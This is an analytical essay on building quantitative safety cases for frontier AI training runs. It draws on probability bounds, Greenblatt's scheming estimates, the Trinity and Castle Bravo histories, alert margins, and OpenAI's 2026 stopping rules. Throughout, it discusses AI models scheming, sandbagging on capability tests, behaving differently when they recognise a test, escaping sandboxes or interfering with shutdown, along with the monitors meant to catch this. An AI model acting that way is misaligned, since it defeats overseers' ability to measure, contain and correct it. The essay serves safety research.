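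Graydon and Holloway found only two techniques with any empirical support, and that support was weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments, and the formula differed from their ratings by about as much as the students' own ratings differed when they repeated the exercise. That is encouraging, but the researchers tuned and tested the formula on the same data. For the other technique, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and answered a survey. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but this is better evidence of their opinions than of the technique's accuracy.

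Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not affect their new method. Because they check the logic first, a case with no evidence about one hazard should fail before anyone calculates a figure. But one of their own examples gives an odd result. An engineer is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis. If the two checks are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the engineer's 90% confidence that the checks are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the multiplication treats both checks as worthless if they overlap. A second favourable result should not make the engineer less confident.

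Avoiding known counterexamples would not be enough. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies that compare a technique's output with the truth. For catastrophic risks from AI, there is very little history to compare with.

Another reply is to use conservative Bayesian methods, which require only one or two judgements from the expert. The calculation then assumes the worst case consistent with those judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors can combine subjective confidence with failure-free testing in this way to get credible worst-case estimates of reliability.

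Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an emergency shutdown switch has no fault, and will not guess how often it would fail if it had one. The switch then works 1,000 times in a row. If a fault would make it fail with probability p, the chance of failure on the next use is:

0.1 × p × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰]

A fault that often causes failures would almost certainly have shown up already, and a very rare one is very unlikely to affect the next use. The worst value of p is in between, at about 1 in 1,000, which gives a chance of failure of roughly 1 in 25,000. The assessor can state that bound without knowing anything more about the fault.

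This method answers the complaint that formulas hide weak evidence, because it counts any doubt the expert leaves against the system. But it works much better for a switch than for a model. The 1,000 trials must resemble real use, and a model, unlike a switch, might recognise a test and behave differently. The initial 90% is also still a judgement that somebody has to defend.

### Greenblatt's odds on scheming

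In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks how much evidence a very demanding safety case would need for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He sets the target at a total existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) of 0.25% over the life of the company that builds the AI.

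Scheming is one of the main obstacles. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that the first such systems would be scheming. Carlsmith (2023) gave a similar figure in *Scheming AIs* for goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme and trained by ordinary methods. This agreement only mildly supports the number, since both are personal estimates that rest on much the same kind of argument.

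Greenblatt then imagines that the evidence turns out well. The model's architecture looks favourable, and so do its behaviour and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. He thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance of this, and that it might bring his estimate of scheming down to around 3%. The gap that remains is easiest to see in odds:

- A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32.3.
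- A probability of 0.25% means odds of 1 to 399.
- To get from one to the other, the odds must fall by a factor of 399 ÷ 32.3, or about 12.3.

Greenblatt gives the figure as 13 to 1, which would bring the risk just below the target. This is a likelihood ratio, meaning that the further evidence must be 13 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. A test that every safe model passes supplies that ratio only if a scheming model would fail it 12 times out of 13, and a scheming model has a strong incentive to pass.

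The developer could instead argue that its controls would stop a scheming model from doing harm. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that control can't reduce the risk even tenfold without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that it can't reduce it fourfold. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of making such high-assurance safety cases if they build this kind of AI within four years, mainly for these reasons and because it is difficult to protect a model from theft by the most capable governments.

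The odds arithmetic is exact, but everything Greenblatt puts into it is judgement. He says that the 0.25% target is his own guess at what would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views, and that he has some sympathy for 1%. Small changes of that kind matter a great deal:

| Probability of scheming before the further argument | Target | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, without the favourable evidence | 0.25% | 133 to 1 |
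| 3%, Greenblatt's favourable case | 0.25% | 12.3 to 1 |
| 3% | 1% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 0.75%, four times as optimistic | 0.25% | 3 to 1 |

The fourfold reduction that Greenblatt thinks control could probably deliver would be enough if either the target were laxer or the assessor more optimistic. He says that other well-regarded researchers hold roughly similar views, and that even those two to four times as optimistic would not expect to confidently rule out scheming. But *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its trainers did not intend, would strongly favour schemers only if it took an unusually bad form, which current reward hacking mostly does not.

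The calculation also leaves out how often scheming would end in disaster. If half of all scheming models would fail or get caught, the 3% becomes a 1.5% risk and the required ratio falls to about 6 to 1. But the 0.25% allowance also has to cover stolen models, people who use AI to seize power, and every other dangerous system the company builds, so scheming by one model cannot use up all of it.

Greenblatt also notes that a single percentage does not distinguish the chance that scheming is not a problem from the chance that a company could show this. A company might reasonably think the first is 80%, but the second may be lower, because safe and dangerous models may look alike in every test it knows how to run.

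## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Every calculated risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe if the argument might contain a mistake. The three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote mainly about particle accelerators, but their formula applies to any safety case:

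P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of harm at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of harm if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The reader should therefore put the total risk at about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the stated figure. More work on the original calculation would not help, because the total would be about the same even if the stated figure were one in a trillion.

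The correction matters much less when the stated risk is higher. With the same two assumptions about flaws, the results are:

| Risk stated in the safety case | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 991 |
| 1 in 10 | very slightly below 1 in 10 |

A flawed argument can overstate a danger as well as understate it. Ord and colleagues accept this for arguments in general, and the last row is an example. But if an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other figure would be.

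Suppose a flawed argument would leave a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. To meet Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million, the chance that the argument is flawed could be at most one in 100,000. It is hard to think of any argument about a neural network that deserves that much trust.

A developer who says only that it is 80% confident that the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is below 1% has left out a number the formula also needs, which is the chance of an attack if that claim is false. If that chance is 20%, the total yearly risk could be as high as 0.8% plus 4%, or 4.8%.

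The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is the hardest figure to estimate. It depends largely on how plausible the harm was before anyone argued against it. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster. A developer whose model already finds serious security flaws cannot give that reply about hacking, because a plausible mechanism exists.

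They also apply the argument to their own reasoning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion and they put it at one in a million, the weighted average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws by where they occur. The theory is the general background knowledge. The model, in the scientific sense, is a simplified description of the case at hand, and the calculation is the arithmetic and computer code that produce the answer. The theory and model need only be accurate enough for the question, as Newton's physics is for most engineering. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then:

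P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of a flaw in the theory behind it. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. A calculation error destroyed a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999. One piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

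In the invented training run, the theory would be the team's beliefs about how reinforcement learning changes an AI model. The scientific model would include the team's list of ways the AI model could escape the sandbox. The calculation would include the script that counted the monitor's alerts. The script is by far the easiest of these to check, but a mistake in it is probably the least dangerous.

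Ord and colleagues look for error rates wherever somebody has counted errors:

- Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, although lives depended on it.
- About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
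- Audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

They infer from the hospital figures that a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable. These rates measure different things, and many of the errors would not change anyone's conclusion. A rounding slip in a medical paper is weak evidence about whether a safety case is fundamentally wrong. Even so, the figures make it very hard to believe that a long argument has only a one in a million chance of a serious flaw.

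Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared it could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

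The argument did turn out to be flawed. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily miss flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

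A flaw in one argument is less dangerous when a second argument does not share its assumptions. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach to address the fear that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create black holes. They argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Planets and stars would then have stopped the similar black holes that cosmic rays produce, and the survival of those planets and stars would be good evidence of safety. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

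*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A figure that small can only be the first term of the formula, because the chance that all three arguments share a mistake must be vastly larger.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The best-documented case of scientists checking whether their own work might end the world comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In August 1946, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller completed a secret report, LA-602, on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

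Air is mostly nitrogen, and at extreme temperatures nitrogen nuclei can collide hard enough to fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. The reaction could spread only if the reacting air gained energy faster than it lost it, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei with enough energy fused whenever they touched, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most powerful likely reaction. Very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

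They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. They found this disquieting, and it would be a thin margin if the case had depended on it alone. But they had two further arguments:

- **Size.** To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. This would take all the energy from about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb fuel, and they thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy could go into heating the air in this way. The first bomb fell short by a factor of roughly a hundred million.
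- **Extra losses.** In a region of hot air that large, light would collide with fast electrons and carry away still more energy.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the main conclusion of LA-602, that no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions was "likely to be started". But the last page of LA-602 describes some "less simple mode of burning" as a distant possibility. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

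In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the unknown mode of burning is a deductiveness doubt and the lack of experiments is an evidential doubt. The exaggerated assumptions dealt with much of the evidential doubt but could not deal with the deductiveness doubt, because a calculation that leaves out a process can be wrong whatever numbers it uses. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, published a more general analysis and concluded that nothing could make the Earth's air or oceans detonate in this way.

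### What the physicists knew before the first test

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, took place on 16 July 1945, thirteen months before the date of LA-602. The caveat on the last page of LA-602 therefore had no effect on the decision to go ahead with the test.

The physicists had discussed the danger long before the test. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Teller raised the possibility in 1942, in a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory, took it to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe checked whether nitrogen nuclei could react in this way and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller later had Konopinski do more careful calculations at Los Alamos, and Bethe said the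 matter was "absolutely clear" before the test.

Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later, when everyone knew the outcome. Konopinski and Teller wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but it was never published, so it is uncertain how closely the earlier reasoning matched LA-602. Teller sounded less sure than Bethe. In October 1945, he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But he was trying to show that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt.

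Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and the people doing them badly wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against the test and another to analyse the problem from scratch, neither of which would have required giving up secrecy.

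### The trouble with "three in a million"

Many accounts say that the physicists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million and went ahead. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the number to a 1959 article in a Sunday newspaper supplement by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, three in a million was a limit. Compton would stop the project unless calculations showed a lower risk, and they supposedly did.

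Horgan reports the figure from the same interview as slightly less than one in three million. A 2025 paper on AI oversight, discussed below, gives it as three in 100,000. The highest of these versions is about ninety times the lowest.

There is little reason to believe any of them. LA-602 contains a ratio of energy losses to gains, but no probability. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations, and Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

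Bethe insisted that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. He was right about the atmosphere, but Ord and colleagues' formula would still have applied to a physicist making that claim in 1945. "Impossible" means that the chance of harm is zero if the argument is sound, so the physicist would still have had to estimate the chance of harm if the argument was flawed.

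### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The designers expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to react and treated the lithium-7 as inert, but according to Ord the lithium-7 contributed more of the energy. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the scientific model. The designers knew the relevant nuclear theory but left out a reaction that mattered.

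Ord argues that before Trinity, people should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in the ignition calculations. Yet nine years later the same laboratory made a major error on a somewhat similar problem, even though it had more time and knew more about fusion. He therefore doubts that the physicists had the earlier risk under control.

That conclusion is a little too strong. One failure does not give an error rate unless we also know how many comparable calculations were right. The two calculations also had different purposes. The Bravo team wanted an accurate prediction, so an error in either direction was possible. LA-602 was a worst-case bound, so many of its numbers could be wrong without affecting its conclusion. Ord's comparison works better for omissions. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also dismissed some reactions as unimportant, and could have made the same kind of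 mistake as the Bravo team made about lithium-7.

### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Compton constant", named after the Trinity story, for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark, a co-author, had helped find the flaw in the Brookhaven argument. The team measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in simple games, and hopes that more realistic versions could eventually yield an estimate of the constant. For now, opinions differ widely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts it at 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton puts it higher still.

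The physicists went ahead with the Trinity test because they had an argument that it could not ignite the atmosphere. There is no good evidence that anyone compared a probability with a limit. Engels and colleagues call the story that Compton did so apocryphal, but they still write that his estimate led him to support the test.

They also point out that a risk taken repeatedly adds up. If each new generation of AI carries an independent 1% chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of having kept control falls to about half after 69 generations. At 10% each, it takes about seven. The risk from a flawed argument may not add up this way, because a developer may rely on the same reasoning every time. Suppose the reasoning has a 1% chance of being wrong, and disaster is certain if it is. The total risk is then 1% however many generations follow, all of it from the first. In practice models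 change, so reasoning that was sound for one generation may fail for the next.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". Ord and colleagues' correction is of little use to someone who already accepts Amodei's figure of 10%, because a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed barely changes it. The correction matters for a developer who publishes a safety case claiming that the risk is extremely low.

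The larger difference between Trinity and AI is that the physicists had a theory that put an upper limit on the effect. They knew roughly how much energy a nitrogen reaction could release, how large a nucleus is and how fast hot electrons radiate. They could set every unknown to its worst plausible value and still find that the reaction would die out. AI developers have no comparable theory of what goals and capabilities a model will have after more training. If they set those unknowns to their worst plausible values, they usually find that the model would be dangerous.

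A control argument comes closest to the method of LA-602, because the developer assumes the worst about the model's intentions. Some limits on what the model can do are physical. For example, a cluster with no network connection cannot send data over the internet, however capable the model is. But the developer also has to limit what the model could achieve through the engineers who read its output and run its code, and there is no equivalent of the radiation formula for that.

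## What can be shown before the model exists

A developer with no theory of what training will produce has to base its safety case on indirect evidence. Before or early in a run, it can test the previous model, smaller models trained in a similar way, the training environment, and checkpoints, which are copies of the new model saved partway through training.

The previous model is the easiest to study, because it is finished and people may have used it for months. Tests of it are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If it could find serious security flaws, the next model almost certainly can too, but its failure to find them is only weak evidence about a successor meant to be more capable.

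Smaller models let a developer test a training method before using it at full scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI's three purposes for its smaller runs in August 2026: to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Small runs serve some of these purposes better than others. A flaw in the sandbox software exists whichever model runs inside it, so a small run may expose it. Good behaviour in a small model is less reliable evidence of how a larger one will behave, since the small model may behave well only because it lacks the skill to misbehave undetected.

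Checkpoints are the only direct evidence about the new model, but that evidence goes out of date as training continues. A checkpoint can also look weaker than it is if testers make little effort to draw out its abilities. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for tests that give an upper limit on capability. They say testers should try as hard as a real attacker would and give the model extra computing power to work on its answers.

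The training environment is built before the run starts, so staff can attack the sandbox, stage misbehaviour for the monitor and practise a shutdown. All the evidence in the invented training run was of this kind. The shutdown drill will probably stay valid for a stronger model, unless the model interferes with the shutdown. The validity of the sandbox test depends much more on how capable the model becomes, so even an argument about containment needs a forecast of capability. If the model ends up better at hacking than the people who attacked the sandbox for three weeks, their failure to get out is weak evidence that the model would fail too.

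### Forecasting what a run will produce

Developers forecast with scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to earlier training runs. A typical one relates the computing power used in training, C, to the loss, L, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

L(C) = E + A × C⁻ᵅ

A developer can model how loss falls with computing power as L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and E is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. The developer estimates E, A and α from a series of small models, then extends the curve to a much larger one. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part of the loss, A/C^α, by about 11%.

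A safety case depends on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and a small error in forecasting each step of a task can become a large error in forecasting the whole task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 independent steps and fails if any step fails. The developer forecasts that the model will succeed at each step 95% of the time, and the true rate is within three percentage points of that. The forecast chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 36%, but the true chance could be anywhere from 19% to 67%.

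| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 92% | 19% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

The forecast for the whole attack can therefore be wrong by 31 points. A model that detects a failed step and tries again will do better than the figures in the table, but then the developer also has to forecast how well it recovers.

The curve above describes how a model learns to predict text, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. The results of reinforcement learning depend on which tasks the developer chose and how it graded them, so a company could predict the loss very accurately and still not know what another month of this training will add.

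According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a proposal that OpenAI made to other developers late that year would use perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a shared safety threshold. Perplexity is a simple function of the loss, so a company could estimate before training whether a run would reach the threshold. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what reinforcement learning has taught them to do, so the judgment would have to rely mostly on the other tests.

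Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, writes that scaling laws are not an exact science and that training can bring surprises despite everyone's best efforts. Campos and colleagues want developers to use forecasts to get safeguards ready in time, and then to check the forecasts by testing. Their instructions for the planning stage do not specify how large a forecast error to allow for. A developer could estimate this by recording a forecast before every run and comparing it with the result. Even a good record would be a limited guide, because each frontier run goes beyond the range of the earlier ones.

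### Leaving room for growth between tests

METR found that company policies typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. A model tested at intervals could be below a dangerous level of capability at one test and above it before the next. To prevent this, a developer can leave a safety margin by setting an alert far enough below the dangerous level that a model could not grow from one to the other between tests.

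Suppose a developer measures a model's hacking ability by the longest task it completes in half of its attempts, with length measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The developer considers 40 hours dangerous. During the run, the length of task the model can complete doubles every four weeks. The team tests a checkpoint every two weeks, then needs another week to score the results and act on them while training continues.

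In the worst case, a checkpoint falls just short of the alert level. The model then trains for two weeks until the next test and for one more week before anyone acts. Three weeks of growth multiply its ability by 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, so the alert has to be at 40 ÷ 1.68, or about 24 hours. If attackers with better tools could get one and a half times as much out of the model as the testers did, the alert has to come down to about 16 hours. In general:

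alert level = dangerous level ÷ (m × 2^((t + r)/d))

Here t is the time between tests, r is the time needed to react, d is the doubling time, and m is the allowance for what the testers failed to draw out. With m at 1.5, the alert level changes as follows:

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to react | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week | 16 hours |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | None, because training stops for each test | 19 hours |
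| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week | 11 hours |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week | 9 hours |

The doubling time is the weakest number here because it is a forecast. If the team sets the alert at 16 hours and the model improves twice as fast as expected, its measured ability could reach 45 hours before anyone acts, or 67 hours when used by the better-equipped attackers. Campos and colleagues recommend scheduling tests both by the growth in computing power and by the calendar. The first keeps up with a run that goes faster than planned, and the second catches improvements that need no further training, such as better tools.

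A wide margin can delay the company. An alert at 16 hours goes off about five weeks before the measured ability would reach 40 hours. If the safeguards for a 40-hour model are not ready when the alert goes off, the company has to wait for them. Even a wide margin can fail if progress is not smooth. A model that learns one new technique and jumps from 10 hours to 60 between tests will pass both the alert and the dangerous level before the next test. The calculation also assumes that every score reflects the model's real ability, so it gives no protection against sandbagging.

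### Doing the work before the run

An alert is of little use if the company has not decided how to respond to it. Campos and colleagues, at the risk management organisation SaferAI, pair each capability threshold with a minimum level of protection. In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company must have a certain level of security against theft. This is meant to keep the risk of a specified amount of economic damage below 1% a year.

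The example has three quantities: the risk the developer will tolerate, the model's capability and the strength of the protection. Any two determine the third. Since few protections work against the worst risks, Campos and colleagues expect that developers will usually have to limit capability. A developer that cannot reach the required protection must pause development until it can. The whole scheme depends on linking test scores to probabilities of damage, which Campos and colleagues concede is still hard.

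Most of this work does not require the finished model. A developer can list the known risks, work out how each might lead to harm, set the thresholds and forecast which ones the run will cross. Campos and colleagues want all of this done before the final run, because strong containment takes a long time to build and commercial pressure to compromise grows as the release date approaches. OpenAI's experience supports the first reason. In August 2026, it wrote that higher security standards for its training environments had required substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delays to its frontier research.

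Developers still have to measure capability and look for unlisted risks during the run itself. Campos and colleagues give an example of such a risk. A developer might check how much dangerous biology a model learned in training. Once models can take in very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge, and the check no longer covers the danger. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this is a deductiveness doubt that appeared only when models changed.

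Belfield wants companies to tell others about a run before it starts. Sixteen of them had promised in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. Belfield suggests that they share:

- the expected start and end dates, and the expected computing power
- a description of the training data
- the expected capability level, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
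- the plan for monitoring capabilities and risks during the run
- the location, ownership, energy source and size of the computing cluster
- the security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

The public could see some of this, and home governments or other trusted bodies could see the rest. The items can also be checked against one another. Suppose a company reports 90 days of training on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and busy 40% of the time. That is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company expects to use only a tenth of that, a regulator has reason to ask what the other chips are for.

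Belfield answers the objection that this would be a burden by pointing out that companies already have the information. Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection because rivals could use the dates to time their own releases. Belfield accepts that companies and governments will have to weigh it item by item. One benefit comes only after the run, when outsiders can compare the expected capability level with the actual one. After several runs they would have a record of forecasting errors, which anyone setting a safety margin needs.

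### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Under the guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, a team must complete safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account in the Chinese financial press, reports that the documentation has to cover three areas:

- **Alignment training.** The team reviews the training data and the grading, repairs tasks that the model could win by cheating, and tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
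- **Containment.** The team protects the sandbox and the systems beneath it in several layers, has testers attack them continually, and keeps records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The team runs systems meant to catch known kinds of misaligned behaviour with few misses, and sets a deadline for responding to priority alerts.

The decision then goes through these steps:

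1. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
3. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by the deadline during the run, the affected training pauses automatically.
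4. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every run that relies on it.

Performance reviews for the leaders responsible for a run also cover the safety case and any incident. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to look for the cause, and the company publishes what they find. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so they can undo its effects. OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them.

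OpenAI does not claim that this documentation is a full safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

卜's account includes no level of confidence that a case must reach. Lehane, who wrote earlier the same month that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress, did not give one either. The vetoes partly make up for this, because the reviewer with the strictest standard decides. They also give the company several chances to catch a mistake. If three reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower because all three read the same case and the same dissent report.

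A veto is still a poor substitute for a stated standard. Outsiders cannot tell how much doubt a reviewer would refuse to accept, and that threshold may change when someone new takes the role. People in two of the three roles are also responsible for research progress, so they may have to veto work they want to succeed. The performance reviews may help, depending on how much safety counts in them.

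The dissent report has a similar weakness. The training team has to respond to it but doesn't have to refute it. Under the guidelines as 卜 describes them, the reviewers could approve a run while the dissenter remained unconvinced. The reviewers should then at least record and justify the doubt they accepted, as Assurance 2.0 requires.

### Approval with conditions

The automatic pause and the prepared plan let the team show reviewers that the run will stop before a problem causes serious harm, instead of having to show that nothing will go badly wrong for a month in a model that changes throughout. A condition set in advance under which a run must pause is called a stopping rule. The basic idea predates these guidelines. In 2023 the UK government described a practice in which companies set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause development if the promised safeguards are not in place.

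A stopping rule makes a poor forecast less damaging. Suppose the team can only put the chance of the model becoming dangerous during the month between 5% and 50%. If the rule would halt the run in time in nine out of ten such cases, the chance of the model becoming dangerous without being stopped in time is between 0.5% and 5%. The team can also improve the rule by running drills and staging misbehaviour, whereas it may have no way to improve the forecast.

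For the invented training run, a conditional approval might read:

- Continue for four weeks or until the run has doubled its computing power, whichever comes first.
- Pause if a checkpoint reaches 16 hours on the hacking tests.
- Pause if the monitor misses more than 3% of newly staged escape attempts.
- Pause if anyone finds a way out of the sandbox.
- Pause if a priority alert goes unacknowledged for 15 minutes.
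- Restart only when the reviewers have approved a revised case.

Most of these conditions depend on something the team can observe during the run, unlike the four-month limit in DeepMind's scheming case. The last condition is included because a team that has just lost a week will be eager to explain the alarm away.

One good feature of OpenAI's automatic pause is that the run stops if nobody responds to an alert, so it doesn't continue just because an engineer is asleep or overwhelmed. But the rule as reported requires only that somebody acknowledge the alert. An engineer could do that in seconds and then investigate for hours while the run continued. A second deadline, for determining what caused the alert, would fix this.

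### Harms that come faster than the pause

A stopping rule's value depends on how quickly the run can stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's November 2026 statement, that research workloads stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

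A halt within 35 seconds is fast enough to limit some harms. Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a halt after 20 minutes, as in the invented drill, would have limited the loss to about $200 million, and a halt after 35 seconds would have limited it to about $6 million.

Other harms take less time than the pause. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can carry about 4.4 gigabytes of stolen data in 35 seconds, and a command that deletes a database may take less than one second. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the instruction to pause. If staff need ten minutes to decide that an alert is real, the pause takes more than ten and a half minutes. The automatic stop removes that delay, but it acts only after the model has reached the internet.

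A developer can admit a good deal of uncertainty about harms that build up slowly and visibly, provided it has tested its stopping rule. It can admit much less about harms that a single action could cause. For those, the safety case has to show before the run starts that the action is impossible or that its effects would be small.

A pause also does not undo a model's earlier effects. If a misaligned model has spent two weeks grading another model's work, stopping it does not remove its influence on the other model. By tracing later uses, as the guidelines require, staff can at least learn where to look for that influence.

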